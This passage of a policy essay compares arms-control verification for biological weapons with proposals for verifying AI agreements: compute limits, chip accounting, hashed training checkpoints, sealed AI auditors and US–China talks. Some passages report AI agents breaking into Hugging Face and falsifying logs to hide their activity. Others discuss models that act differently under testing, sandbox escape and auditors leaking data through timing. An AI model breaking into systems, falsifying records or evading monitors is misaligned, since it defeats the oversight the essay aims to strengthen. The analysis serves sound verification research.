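Alan Zelicoff, a scientist at the Sandia weapons laboratory and a member of the American delegation, explains in *An Impractical Protocol* why the United States doubted that inspections could work. He compares biology with the subjects of earlier treaties. Inspectors can count missiles, instruments can measure the yield of a nuclear test, and chemical weapons contain toxic substances that do not occur in nature. Dangerous microbes, however, occur in nature, and doctors and vaccine makers have good reasons to grow them.

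Almost everything a biological-weapons programme needs has a lawful use. Zelicoff wrote that a vaccine plant has every feature of a weapons plant except the final step of filling the weapons. The difference lies in the owner's intent, which inspectors cannot observe.

Measuring quantities does not help much either. IAEA inspectors can account for a plant's plutonium because it does not multiply in storage, but 20 doublings turn one unit of microbes into more than a million. A state could keep a small lawful culture and no stockpile, then take over a civilian plant when it wanted a weapon. Ward adds that a few kilograms of agent could harm thousands of people and that the equipment might fit in a single room.

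Iraq provides the best test of what determined inspectors can do. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors had the right to go anywhere without notice. Zelicoff stressed that they still failed to uncover the full extent of the biological programme. But they noticed that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which microbes multiply, than its hospitals could have used, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk for an offensive programme. It did not admit putting them into weapons until August, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected. Even the first admission took four years, with inspectors having access that only a defeated country would have had to grant.

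### The protocol talks and the American rejection

After Bill Clinton took office, the United States agreed to negotiate. His administration still doubted that anyone could verify the ban, but thought more openness could deter cheating. In 1994 the convention's members set up a negotiating body, again under Tóth, to draft a binding addition to the convention, called the protocol.

In March 2001 Tóth issued a compromise text. Members would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants and accept occasional visits to sites chosen at random. They could ask for further visits to clear up doubts and request an investigation if they suspected a violation.

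On 25 July Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, told the other negotiators that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". His statement appears in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), published by the State Department's International Information Programs. He said the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of sites that could do relevant work, and their number kept changing. He said members would declare an almost random set of these sites, visitors would see a random sample of that set, and most visits would take place in countries unlikely to cheat. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and decided that even those would not give accurate or complete information.

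Mahley also objected that visits would put secrets at risk. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme. In industry, even a plant's layout or capacity could help a competitor, and a company that covered its equipment might look guilty. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, he was saying that no level of access would be both informative enough and safe enough. He also objected to pressure from some developing countries to weaken export controls on biological equipment.

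Pearson, Dando and Sims replied in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001) that the text covered the most relevant sites and was never meant to cover every capable one. National surveys had found 30 to 50 such sites in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 across the five Nordic countries. These numbers do not contradict Mahley's figure, because the two sides were counting different things. The main question was whether a country that cheated would use a declared site.

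*Allergic Reaction*, by Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a biologist who supported the protocol, gave the best answer to that. A former senior CIA official had argued that a government would ideally hide a weapons programme inside a commercial plant, which would give it an excuse to buy equipment. If such plants might receive visitors, the programme would have to move to a secret site, where any sign of activity would be harder to explain. Rosenberg also pointed out that American negotiators had narrowed the declarations, ruled out sampling during visits and given the host country control over access. They had therefore helped create the weakness Mahley complained of.

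On secrets, she cited Mahley's own testimony to Congress in September 2000. He had said that experience with chemical inspections showed how to protect confidential information and that the effect on American sites "should be manageable".

The most useful evidence came from practice visits, but the results conflicted. Between 1994 and 1996 the United States ran mock inspections at vaccine plants, university laboratories and defence sites. Zelicoff reported that inspectors left lawful sites less confident than when they arrived, often because no one kept complete central records of the microbes there. Only investigations of a specific alleged attack gave clear results. Rosenberg counted 12 trial visits by other countries, which concluded each time that routine visits would increase confidence and could be carried out without revealing secrets.

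An invented example shows why both could be right. Suppose one site in 50 hides weapons work, and inspectors find something odd at 90 per cent of those sites and 60 per cent of the others. An odd finding then raises the chance that a site hides weapons work only from 2 to 3 per cent. If better preparation cuts the rate at sites without weapons work to 10 per cent, the same finding raises that chance to about 16 per cent.

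More trials could have measured those rates, especially if some sites had staged a hidden violation without telling the inspectors. Neither Zelicoff nor Rosenberg describes such a test. The American results also did not get the scrutiny they needed because, according to Zelicoff, one National Security Council official blocked their release until late in the talks.

Ward argues that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection. Russia wanted to set permitted quantities for each agent, which could have given legal cover to a weapons programme. China and Russia opposed investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, and Iran said there would be no protocol unless the members settled the question of exports. In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and others asked to go back to the older draft, which was full of unresolved disagreements.

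These obstacles were serious, but Ward goes too far in treating failure as inevitable. He concedes that similar last-minute demands had not stopped the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties. Pearson and colleagues report that in the two days before Mahley spoke, statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states backed Tóth's text as the basis for a decision.

### Political disagreement or an uncheckable activity

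In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), a study of test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that disputes about verification often reflect disagreements over whether to have an agreement at all. In her view, these disagreements divide people within each government as well as the governments themselves, and the usual American assumptions about verification make a stable agreement harder to reach. Van der Vink and Paine, whose article has the same title, reached a similar view of the dispute over test yields. Mahley and Zelicoff, by contrast, held that no acceptable amount of inspection would work for biological weapons.

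If Gallagher is right about a dispute, a change of policy should end it even if monitoring has not improved. If the activity itself is the obstacle, supporters and opponents of an agreement should acknowledge the same limits, and those limits should remain after a change of government.

The troop talks fit Gallagher's explanation well. In 1989 the two alliances disagreed about troop numbers at least as much as in 1976, yet they had a treaty within two years of Gorbachev's announcement.

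The biological-weapons talks are a more mixed case. Rosenberg supported the protocol, but she agreed with three successive American administrations that it could not verify the ban by the American standard, which requires a high chance of catching a violation before it becomes a military threat. Their agreement is strong evidence that the technical limits were real.

But the limits do not explain why the Clinton administration negotiated and the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol. In September 2000 Mahley told Congress that greater openness could "complicate the efforts of countries to cheat". Ten months later he said the draft would do little to deter them. The compromise text was new, but the American mock inspections had ended in 1996, and Mahley described his objections as long-standing. The two presidents differed in how much they would accept in return for a modest gain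 in openness. Most American allies knew about the same limits and still wanted the protocol.

Secrecy probably mattered too. In September 2001 the press revealed that the United States had secretly built a plant for producing biological agents and a model of a biological bomb, both for defensive research. The Arms Control Association argued that the United States had rejected the protocol partly to keep such projects from outside scrutiny. The projects also illustrate the technical problem, because an inspector who found a model bomb would have had only the host's word that it was for defence.

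States can reach arms-control agreements without verification. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40 per cent of 128 arms-control treaties have no oversight. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was easy to sign partly because states did not have to open their laboratories to inspection. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran a very large secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. The convention's members are still trying to add oversight, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) shows that their latest attempt also has to proceed by consensus.

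## What an agreement on AI would have to verify

The United States rejected the biological-weapons protocol partly because a lawful laboratory and a banned one can look alike. Data centres pose a similar problem, since the same building can be used to train a medical model or one that helps attackers break into computer networks. But the most capable AI systems also depend on thousands of specialised chips running for months. Inspectors can count chips, so most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with them.

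A developer trains a model by running data through these chips and repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, given in FLOP. For language models, a common approximation is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of words or word fragments in the training data. A model with 1 trillion weights trained on 17 trillion fragments takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model without repeating the training.

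### What states might limit

| Possible limit | What outsiders could observe | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a set size | Chips, buildings, power use, traffic between chips | Runs split between sites or kept just under the limit |
| Stocks of AI chips | Factory output, sales records, chips on site | Chips sold before the records began |
| AI systems doing AI research | Use of large data centres, experiment records, staff | Small experiments inside a lawful company |
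| Certain uses, such as weapons | Tests, the devices themselves | Software changed after an inspection |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, shows that many different rules would require inspectors to first establish which models, data and code ran on large clusters of chips. These include rules requiring states to test models for danger, halt risky training or share their best systems.

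A limit on AI-run research would be hard to check, because a company could use an undeclared model only for its own research and sell nothing that revealed it. Any of the staff involved might still report a violation, and the papers on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini list 287 and 1,254 contributors. But a violator needs to involve fewer people as AI systems do more of the research.

Limits on military use are even harder to verify. In November 2026, the American treasury secretary said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. The best evidence would be inside the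 command systems that armies guard most closely. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect that even five years of serious work would make rules on AI-enabled weapons verifiable only to a limited degree.

### Checking a limit on training compute

Suppose two states agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP unless the model passes agreed safety tests. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, inspectors would have to find all the large clusters, confirm what the declared training runs were, rule out undeclared work on the same chips, and test whether the declared work followed the rules. A state that wanted to cheat would try to evade whichever check was weakest, so all four would have to be reliable.

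To find the clusters, each state would declare its chips and their locations, and inspectors would check a random sample. If 2 per cent of a million declared chips had disappeared, a sample of 150 would include at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time. The missing 20,000 chips could matter a great deal, because together they could do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. But sampling declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones, the same gap that let Iraq hide its enrichment work from the IAEA. So inspectors would also need factory and sales records, including for chips already sold. Analysts expected Nvidia alone to ship 1.5 to 2 million of its H100 chips in 2024.

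Satellites would help find large data centres, which need big buildings, heavy power lines and cooling equipment, and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. A state could build underground or under water, or spread the chips over many smaller sites. Small training runs also leave much less to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 120 American homes. Satellite images also cannot show what a known data centre is computing, just as they cannot show how many warheads are inside a closed silo.

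Inspectors could confirm a declared training run without taking the weights away. During training, the developer would regularly save a copy of the model and compute its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the copy but does not reveal its contents. The developer would hand over each hash immediately and keep the copy. Later, inspectors would choose some intervals of the run at random, and the developer would supply the saved models and data for them. Inspectors would check the models against the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed them. Trusted chips would then repeat the training for each interval and check that it produced the next saved model.

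If 5 per cent of the intervals were false, repeating 60 of them would expose one about 95 per cent of the time. In a run with 10,000 intervals, that would take only 0.6 per cent of the original compute. If one interval in 1,000 were false, the same check would expose one only 6 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might fabricate intervals that pass the check, and researchers have no complete defence against this yet.

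Businesses also need to check computations they cannot see. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay a company to adapt its secret model. The company records the values that pass between blocks of the model and gives the customer hashes of them. A protected part of a processor can then repeat small pieces of the work on demand. A government determined to cheat would have far more resources than such a company, but the tool could give verification researchers a working system to attack and improve.

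The weights would still have to go somewhere for the checks, and Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the rival states would build, inspect and guard together. The developer would supply the weights and the tester would supply the questions. Neither would see the other's material, and only a short result, such as pass or fail, would come out. The "yes/no" test at the British enrichment plant worked on the same principle.

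Even after verifying a training run, inspectors would need to check that the data centre did nothing else. They could calculate how much power the declared work should have needed and compare it with meter readings. If the comparison has an error of 5 per cent, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of about 5,000. In 90 days those could do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a sixth of the limit. Plutonium accounting has the same weakness at large plants, where a small percentage error can hide a large amount of material.

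Devices that record network traffic could help show that a declaration of an AI cluster's work is complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers an outline design for a gateway that captures the data entering and leaving a cluster so that both sides can check it later. Separate tests would still have to show that the declared work is allowed.

### How ready the methods are

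Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to detect violations, each with different problems.

| Method | How it could expose a violation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features |
| Network taps | Traffic does not match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
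| Power and other sensors | Readings do not match the declared work | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a violation | A state may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Staff accounts conflict | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal it | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

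The last three could start fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. They calculate that replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort, and that engineers might design and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. The five-year estimate is plausible if governments pay for the work. The estimate of several months is hard to reconcile with what Baker and colleagues found, which is that precise monitoring might need a device for every chip, or millions of devices in total.

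Ansari rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. A meter built into each chip to count its operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to be useful. Engineers could use a building's electricity meters now, but nobody has published how often this method would misidentify other heavy computing as AI training. In data centres whose operators cooperate, software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. If it also misclassified 5 per cent of other work, it would flag 50 of every 1,000 lawful jobs. As of April 2026, researchers had not systematically tested the software against people trying to disguise their training.

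Work on that problem has begun. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) cites recordings of the current that Nvidia H200 chips draw, including some made during training hidden inside work that the operator had declared as serving users. Ansari thinks engineers cannot make hardware that a government could never break into, so they should aim for equipment that shows when it has been tampered with, like the IAEA's seals.

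The proposals also come from a small group of people. Miles Brundage, for example, is an author of both the RAND and the Oxford reports, so the agreement between those reports is weaker evidence than it looks. Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues reported grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one leading family of devices and expected a further $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. By comparison, Project Vela gave seismology about $18 million a year at 1960 prices. The newest proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), has Chinese and Western authors, but it too calls for more research and testing before the two countries can choose practical arrangements.

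### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Governments care about what a model can do, and training compute is only an indirect measure of that. The measure becomes less reliable over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, a capability that needs *C* FLOP today will need *C* ÷ *g*^*t* FLOP after *t* years. The table starts from 10²⁶ FLOP, which about 32,000 chips could perform in 90 days at the speed assumed above.

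| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9,900 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 900 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 |

Faster chips would further reduce the numbers in the last column. At a rate of six times a year, the run would already need fewer than the "thousands" of chips that Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to cover.

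The rate at which AI training becomes more efficient is poorly known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six times a year, from a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, apparently from the same study, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The paper also cites a gain of 3.2 times a year in the efficiency of running models, which is separate from training efficiency.

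Other methods give even less certainty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models with earlier ones they matched using less compute, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year. The median is about 10, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable because it has so few cases.

The average can also hide sudden jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change of model design, the switch to the transformer. A limit could therefore work for years and then become far too high after one discovery. The same research is somewhat reassuring about very small runs, since those of about 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained only 20-fold over a decade in which the usual estimate of progress is 22,000-fold. But those runs are ten billion times smaller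 than the limit in the example, so they are weak evidence about a run of 900 chips.

If the states lowered the limit every year, inspectors would have many more data centres to check, just as a more sensitive seismic network gave its analysts more earthquakes to explain. Their work would also grow if the limit stayed the same. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so more lawful developers would cross the limit, while some dangerous models stayed under it. Baker and colleagues conclude that no compute limit can hold back a capability indefinitely, but they think verification could give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before others can build them.

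Existing rules offer little to build on. The European Union presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risks. Its law allows updates to that threshold but has no automatic formula for them. The United States introduced reporting requirements based on compute in 2023 and revoked them in January 2025. Both the EU and the United States relied on developers' own figures, and Ansari finds that neither created an independent technical way to check them.

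### The nuclear comparison and its critics

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is an early and fairly hopeful account of what AI negotiators could learn from nuclear treaties. Baker considered only training on thousands of chips, with checks built into the chips. He argued that, with enough preparation, the problems of secrecy, cost and legal authority would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators had overcome. For instance, states might disclose where their data centres are, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear bases.

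Baker asked engineers to prepare by developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and governments to prepare by setting up a limited verification system that they could expand later. He based the proposal for governments on nuclear verification, in which the strongest systems all grew out of weaker ones.

The technical proposals have advanced since then and moved away from Baker's original approach. By 2025 he and his colleagues doubted that chips' built-in security features were reliable enough, and gave more weight to separate devices and to staff. They also covered running models, as well as training them. Governments have done much less. The American reporting rule might have become the first step towards the limited system he wanted, but it lasted little more than a year. Some of his nuclear examples are also weaker now, since New START has expired and the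 IAEA cannot check most of Iran's uranium.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare AI arms control to nuclear arms control because the latter has the longest record of hostile powers verifying agreements. But they point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by counting neutrons. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI model will cause harm. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, and that the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

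This objection is strong against an agreement that limits dangerous capabilities directly, but weaker against one that limits compute, because inspectors can count chips. A compute limit does not remove the problem, though, since someone still has to decide how much compute makes a model dangerous.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 analysis from Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that AI has a harder dual-use problem than earlier weapons. They contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Sarin suits their argument better than uranium would, though, because uranium also has civilian uses and the IAEA has inspected civilian nuclear plants for decades.

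A more important difference is that models are easy to copy. Nobody can duplicate a kilogram of plutonium, but a model with 1 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. In this respect a finished model is more like a culture of microbes. Inspectors might verify every large training run and still not know who had copies of the resulting models.

Comparing individual tools is therefore more useful than comparing whole technologies. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) does this for the IAEA. Seals and cameras could work in data centres much as they do in nuclear plants. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also visit during construction to check for hidden rooms. But swipe sampling has no obvious equivalent, because computation leaves no dust to sample.

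### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases and used inspectors from an international institution in 5 per cent. Treaties with more members used institutional inspectors in 47 per cent of cases. Those institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

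Judging by this record, an agreement between just the United States and China would probably rely on their own inspectors, while a wider treaty would need an institution. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new one, modelled on the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

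They would also like an AI treaty with many members to forbid interference with national technical means of monitoring. They call this new because only two-party treaties in their data contain such a rule. Their data seem to be incomplete, since the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the comprehensive test ban both have many members and contain the rule.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that a network of national AI safety institutes oversee audits of models trained above a compute threshold. This would avoid building an organisation from scratch, but each government would have to trust institutes that answer to its rivals.

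Any inspectorate would struggle to hire AI engineers. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI systems might eventually do some of the auditing. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could erase an AI auditor's memory, unlike a person's, after it had examined secret code. But each side would need to be sure the other had not tampered with the auditor, and it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough.

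Under the Uppsala plan, unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to make an accusation. This matters because states rarely demand special inspections of a country that a great power protects. However, an automatic trigger needs a known false-alarm rate, and nobody has measured one for power monitoring. If the trigger often sent inspectors to lawful data centres, companies and governments would soon want to switch it off.

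Wan and colleagues, who scored treaties on their verification, expect governments to accept reporting duties and inspections triggered by set events more readily than deep access to AI systems and training data. Reports and trigger events could show governments where to look, but inspectors would still need some way to examine code and weights to confirm what a data centre had trained.

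## What AI analysis could add to US–China talks on AI

So far, the United States and China have agreed only to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They agreed to both in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and neither step limits the AI that companies or militaries may build.

### Where the talks stand

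The two governments published the September terms in almost identical words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts together. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", the name Donald Trump prefers, while the Chinese text called it AI. Neither text defined an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) added that it was unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other.

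Trump had kept expectations for the summit low, saying beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Afterwards, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to a rival (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

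His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more forthcoming. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that their interests would not always coincide.

Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

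At that meeting, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The White House had not published its own account by the next day. Bessent announced on television a pledge to keep humans involved in major military operations, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. Neither government has said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

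Trump also told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, HuffPost's Greek edition reported. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not list any guardrails either.

By early December it was unclear whether the dialogue or the incident channel was working. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Military contacts were more regular. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists two working-group meetings in November, but a memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly because American officials disagreed about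 it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Which obstacles better analysis could reach

Officials and analysts describe different obstacles for different subjects, so a single verdict on "the AI talks" would mislead.

| Subject | Main obstacle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of incidents | Undefined terms, some disputed facts | No agreed definition or threshold |
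| Exchanging test methods | Access | Trump does not want to open up American technology |
| Human control of military AI | Access | Proof would lie inside secret command systems |
| Slowing or capping development | Interests | Both sides reject a slowdown |

There is unusually direct evidence that the two countries' interests conflict over slowing AI development. On 20 November, Trump said that they could set up safeguards together, but also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, answered American calls for a slower pace by saying "Development is paramount". Gao does not speak for the government, but no Chinese official has offered to accept a limit on development.

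Talks also depend on facts. In October James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) gives his reasons: the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Their different views of the risks may partly reflect their interests, since a government that hopes to win a race has a motive to believe the race is safe.

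Even the size of the American lead is in dispute. Trump puts it at a year or more. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models scored only about 3 per cent below their American rivals on benchmarks, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Both could be right, because a small gap in test scores can correspond to many months of work. The size of the lead affects what each side wants. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

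### Reading the records of an incident

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research group Forethought, argues that people should speed up development of the AI applications that would help most with AI's dangers. These applications include tools for negotiating agreements and verifying compliance.

The incident channel offers an early use for such tools. In July nearly 700 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an exercise by OpenAI. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. If one country's agents entered sensitive networks in the other, it is unclear how the first government could show that it had not ordered an attack, a problem the researcher Christopher LaRoche raises in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety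 talks*.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. AI could speed up the next step, in which technical staff reconstruct what the agent did. A program could match millions of entries in the victim's logs against the developer's records and show where the agent got in, what it copied and whether it was still active.

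The victim's logs, however, may look the same whether the agent escaped or someone sent it. The agent's instructions would show which happened, but only the developer has them. A government that wanted to prove its innocence would have to disclose records from one of its leading AI companies. Better analysis would make those records easier to interpret, but it could not replace them.

The records must also be genuine. The agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so investigators would need copies from equipment the agents could not reach. If a developer deposited a hash of each log as it was written, a foreign government could later check that nobody had altered the log since. The check would not detect changes that an agent or an official made before the developer computed the hash.

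Experience with other monitoring data suggests that AI will also find more events for people to explain. An automated search of seismic recordings around Lop Nur returned 30 events where the reviewed bulletin listed one. A similar search for suspicious AI agents might generate more reports than a new hotline could handle, unless the governments agreed beforehand which cases to ignore.

### Testing models without revealing them

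The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would need less access than an inspection, because a laboratory can explain how it tests a model without handing the model over. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests starting with tests for loss of control and with models that behave differently once they recognise that they are being tested. He also wants the two sides to discuss how to build sandboxes, closed environments that a model cannot escape.

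Some methods are themselves sensitive. A thorough test of whether a model can break into a power grid contains a lot of information that would help someone do it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposes "selective sharing", in which governments start by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, including some that is already public, and share more over time.

For a treaty that required proof, the more ambitious idea is to run an AI auditor inside a sealed site, such as the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, and erase its memory afterwards. The auditor could examine far more than any government would show a foreign engineer, while revealing much less.

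Such an auditor would need to reveal very little. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so 1,000 answers could reveal at most 1,000 bits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 trillion bits. The answers would therefore reveal at most one part in 16 billion, far too little for anyone to copy the model.

But the number of bits does not measure how sensitive an answer is. A rival could learn from one bit whether a model can break into a particular kind of military network. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions before the auditor saw the model, and on how many times anyone could ask them.

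The main objection is that someone has to supply the auditor. An American company would worry that an auditor from China might leak information beyond the agreed answers, perhaps by varying how long it took to reply. The Chinese government would worry that an auditor from the United States had hidden instructions to pass American models. Limiting the auditor's output to a few fixed words at fixed times deals with the first worry. The second has no such simple fix, because engineers cannot yet rule out hidden behaviour by reading a model's weights.

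AI could also help people invent checks that need no auditor. Specialists spent years developing the yes-or-no enrichment detector at the British plant, and software can compare many more combinations of sensors, thresholds and access rules than a small team can. This seems a more promising use for the next few years, because engineers from both countries could examine the finished device without trusting the AI that proposed it.

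### Drafting joint findings

The best-known experiment on AI as a mediator involved members of the public rather than governments. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked small groups of people in Britain for their opinions on disputed political questions. Their system wrote several statements, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the one likely to win the most support. The members criticised that statement and the system revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The project involved 5,734 participants, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards.

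That result is encouraging, but 56 per cent is only a modest preference over human writers, and the participants had no secrets to protect and no ministry to answer to. Choosing words by how many people will accept them is also risky. In 1958 both sides accepted the clause on inspections because each could read it in its own way, and a system rewarded for agreement would probably be good at finding similarly ambiguous wording.

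The same technology could instead look for ambiguity. Seismologists lost time in 1959 because the English and Russian texts of their report seemed to require different instruments. A language model could compare the English and Chinese drafts of a finding line by line and list every phrase that might impose different duties. The negotiators would then choose the wording. In the September statements, for instance, the next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. That difference is harmless, but a similar one in a reporting deadline might matter.

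The incident channel needs this kind of work now. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether "incident" covers a stolen model, a break-in that uses AI or a market crash. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants the two governments to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which accidents each side must report.

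Negotiators could ask an AI system to invent several hundred varied incidents, including near misses and cases with an unknown cause. Officials in Washington and Beijing would separately mark which ones they would report under a draft definition. If they disagreed on 60 of 300 cases, they could read those 60 to find out which words in the definition caused the disagreement. The exercise would reveal few secrets because the cases would be imaginary. It would also quickly show whether one side wanted a definition so narrow that it would never have to report anything.

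### Showing governments the risks

Research on fallout and missile defence affected what governments wanted as well as what they could check, and AI analysis might do the same. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says there is a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error might start, widen or prolong a war. AI systems could simulate thousands of crises between fictional commanders, change one condition at a time and record which changes led to fighting.

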